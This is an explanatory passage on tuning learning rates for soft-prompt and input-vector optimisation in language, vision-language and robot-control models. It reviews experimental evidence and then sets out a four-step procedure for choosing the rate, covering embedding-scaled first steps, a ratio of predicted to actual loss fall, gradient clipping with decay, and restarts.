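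Random variation between runs can be as large as the effect of tuning. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in images, with ten example images per subject area. It used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.005 and cosine decay, and results differed by 20 to 28% between random seeds. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) found that results were nearly the same across three seeds for Qwen 3.5 9B but varied much more for Llama 3.2 1B. Initialising the soft prompt from text generally worked better for Llama, while random initialisation worked slightly better for Qwen.

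Some failures have nothing to do with the learning rate. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also optimised vectors for a robot-control model that puts objects into a cabinet. Vectors in the language part of the input gave a success rate of 1.7%, below the unmodified model's 5%. Changing the learning rate, the number of vectors or the number of steps did not reliably improve this. The loss depended on those vectors only indirectly. Adding vectors to the input of the module that produces the robot's movements raised the success rate to 23.3%.

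Optimising to a lower loss can also worsen performance on new cases. A robot model succeeded at a drawer-opening task 30% of the time before optimisation. Optimising for all 2,000 steps reduced its success rate to 21.7%, while stopping at 750 steps raised it to 45%.

Comparing two methods or models at a single learning rate can be misleading because good rates differ so much. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) showed this for LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a model's weights. Variants of LoRA performed about equally well once each had its own learning rate, although one needed a rate more than ten times lower than the standard version. Comparing trained and untrained GPT-2 at a single rate can mislead in the same way, because their embeddings differ in length by a factor of seven.

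### A tuning procedure

This evidence suggests a procedure for choosing the learning rate, although some of its steps still need testing.

1. **Scale the first step to the embedding length.** For Adam, set η = s‖e‖/√d, where ‖e‖ is the typical length of a token embedding and s is the fraction of that length that the first step should cover. The best rate for GPT-2 corresponds to s = 0.35, so a sensible first search would cover values several times smaller and larger. Whether the same s works in other models is an open question. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) measured a different quantity, random noise, in the same unit. A noise level of 0.33 times the root-mean-square embedding norm worked best across several models, and most values below 1 worked well.

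2. **Compare the predicted change in the loss with the actual one.** If g is the gradient and δ the step, the tangent predicts that the loss will fall by −gᵀδ. The next iteration computes the actual loss anyway, so the comparison takes almost no extra computation. The results for one step of plain gradient descent from (2, 1) in the two-number example are as follows.

| η | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Actual ÷ predicted |
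|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.329 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.362 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | −0.224 | −0.11 |

If the loss has constant curvature λ along the step, this ratio is 1 − ½ηλ. It is ½ when the step lands exactly at the lowest point in that direction, and negative when the step increases the loss. A ratio close to 1 means that a longer step would probably lower the loss further, and a ratio well below ½ means that the step is too long. With Adam, a single ratio can be misleading because the step also depends on earlier gradients, so it is better to average over several steps. The ratio also doesn't show whether progress is slow in the weak directions, because the strong ones dominate both the predicted and the actual change. None of the input-optimisation experiments described here tested the ratio as a guide to step size.

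3. **Clip the gradient and decay the learning rate.** Słowikowski and Majewski tested this combination on GPT-2, and it improved recovery. Testing each change separately would show whether both are necessary. If the loss is still falling steadily when the learning rate approaches zero, repeat the run with a larger budget and a correspondingly slower decay. Their results at 250 to 2,000 steps support this.

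4. **Restart from a different embedding if the run fails.** The differences between seeds in soft-prompt tuning suggest that restarts would help, but neither those experiments nor Słowikowski and Majewski's tried restarting failed runs. When recovering words, it is easy to tell when to restart. In their experiments, correct tokens reproduced the target almost to the limit of numerical precision, and the accumulated error of failed prompts was about ten orders of magnitude larger. A procedure could therefore restart at the first position where no candidate matches, before the error spreads. If each attempt failed independently 3.9% of the time, a second attempt would reduce the failure rate to about 0.15%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the same common words are likely to fail again.
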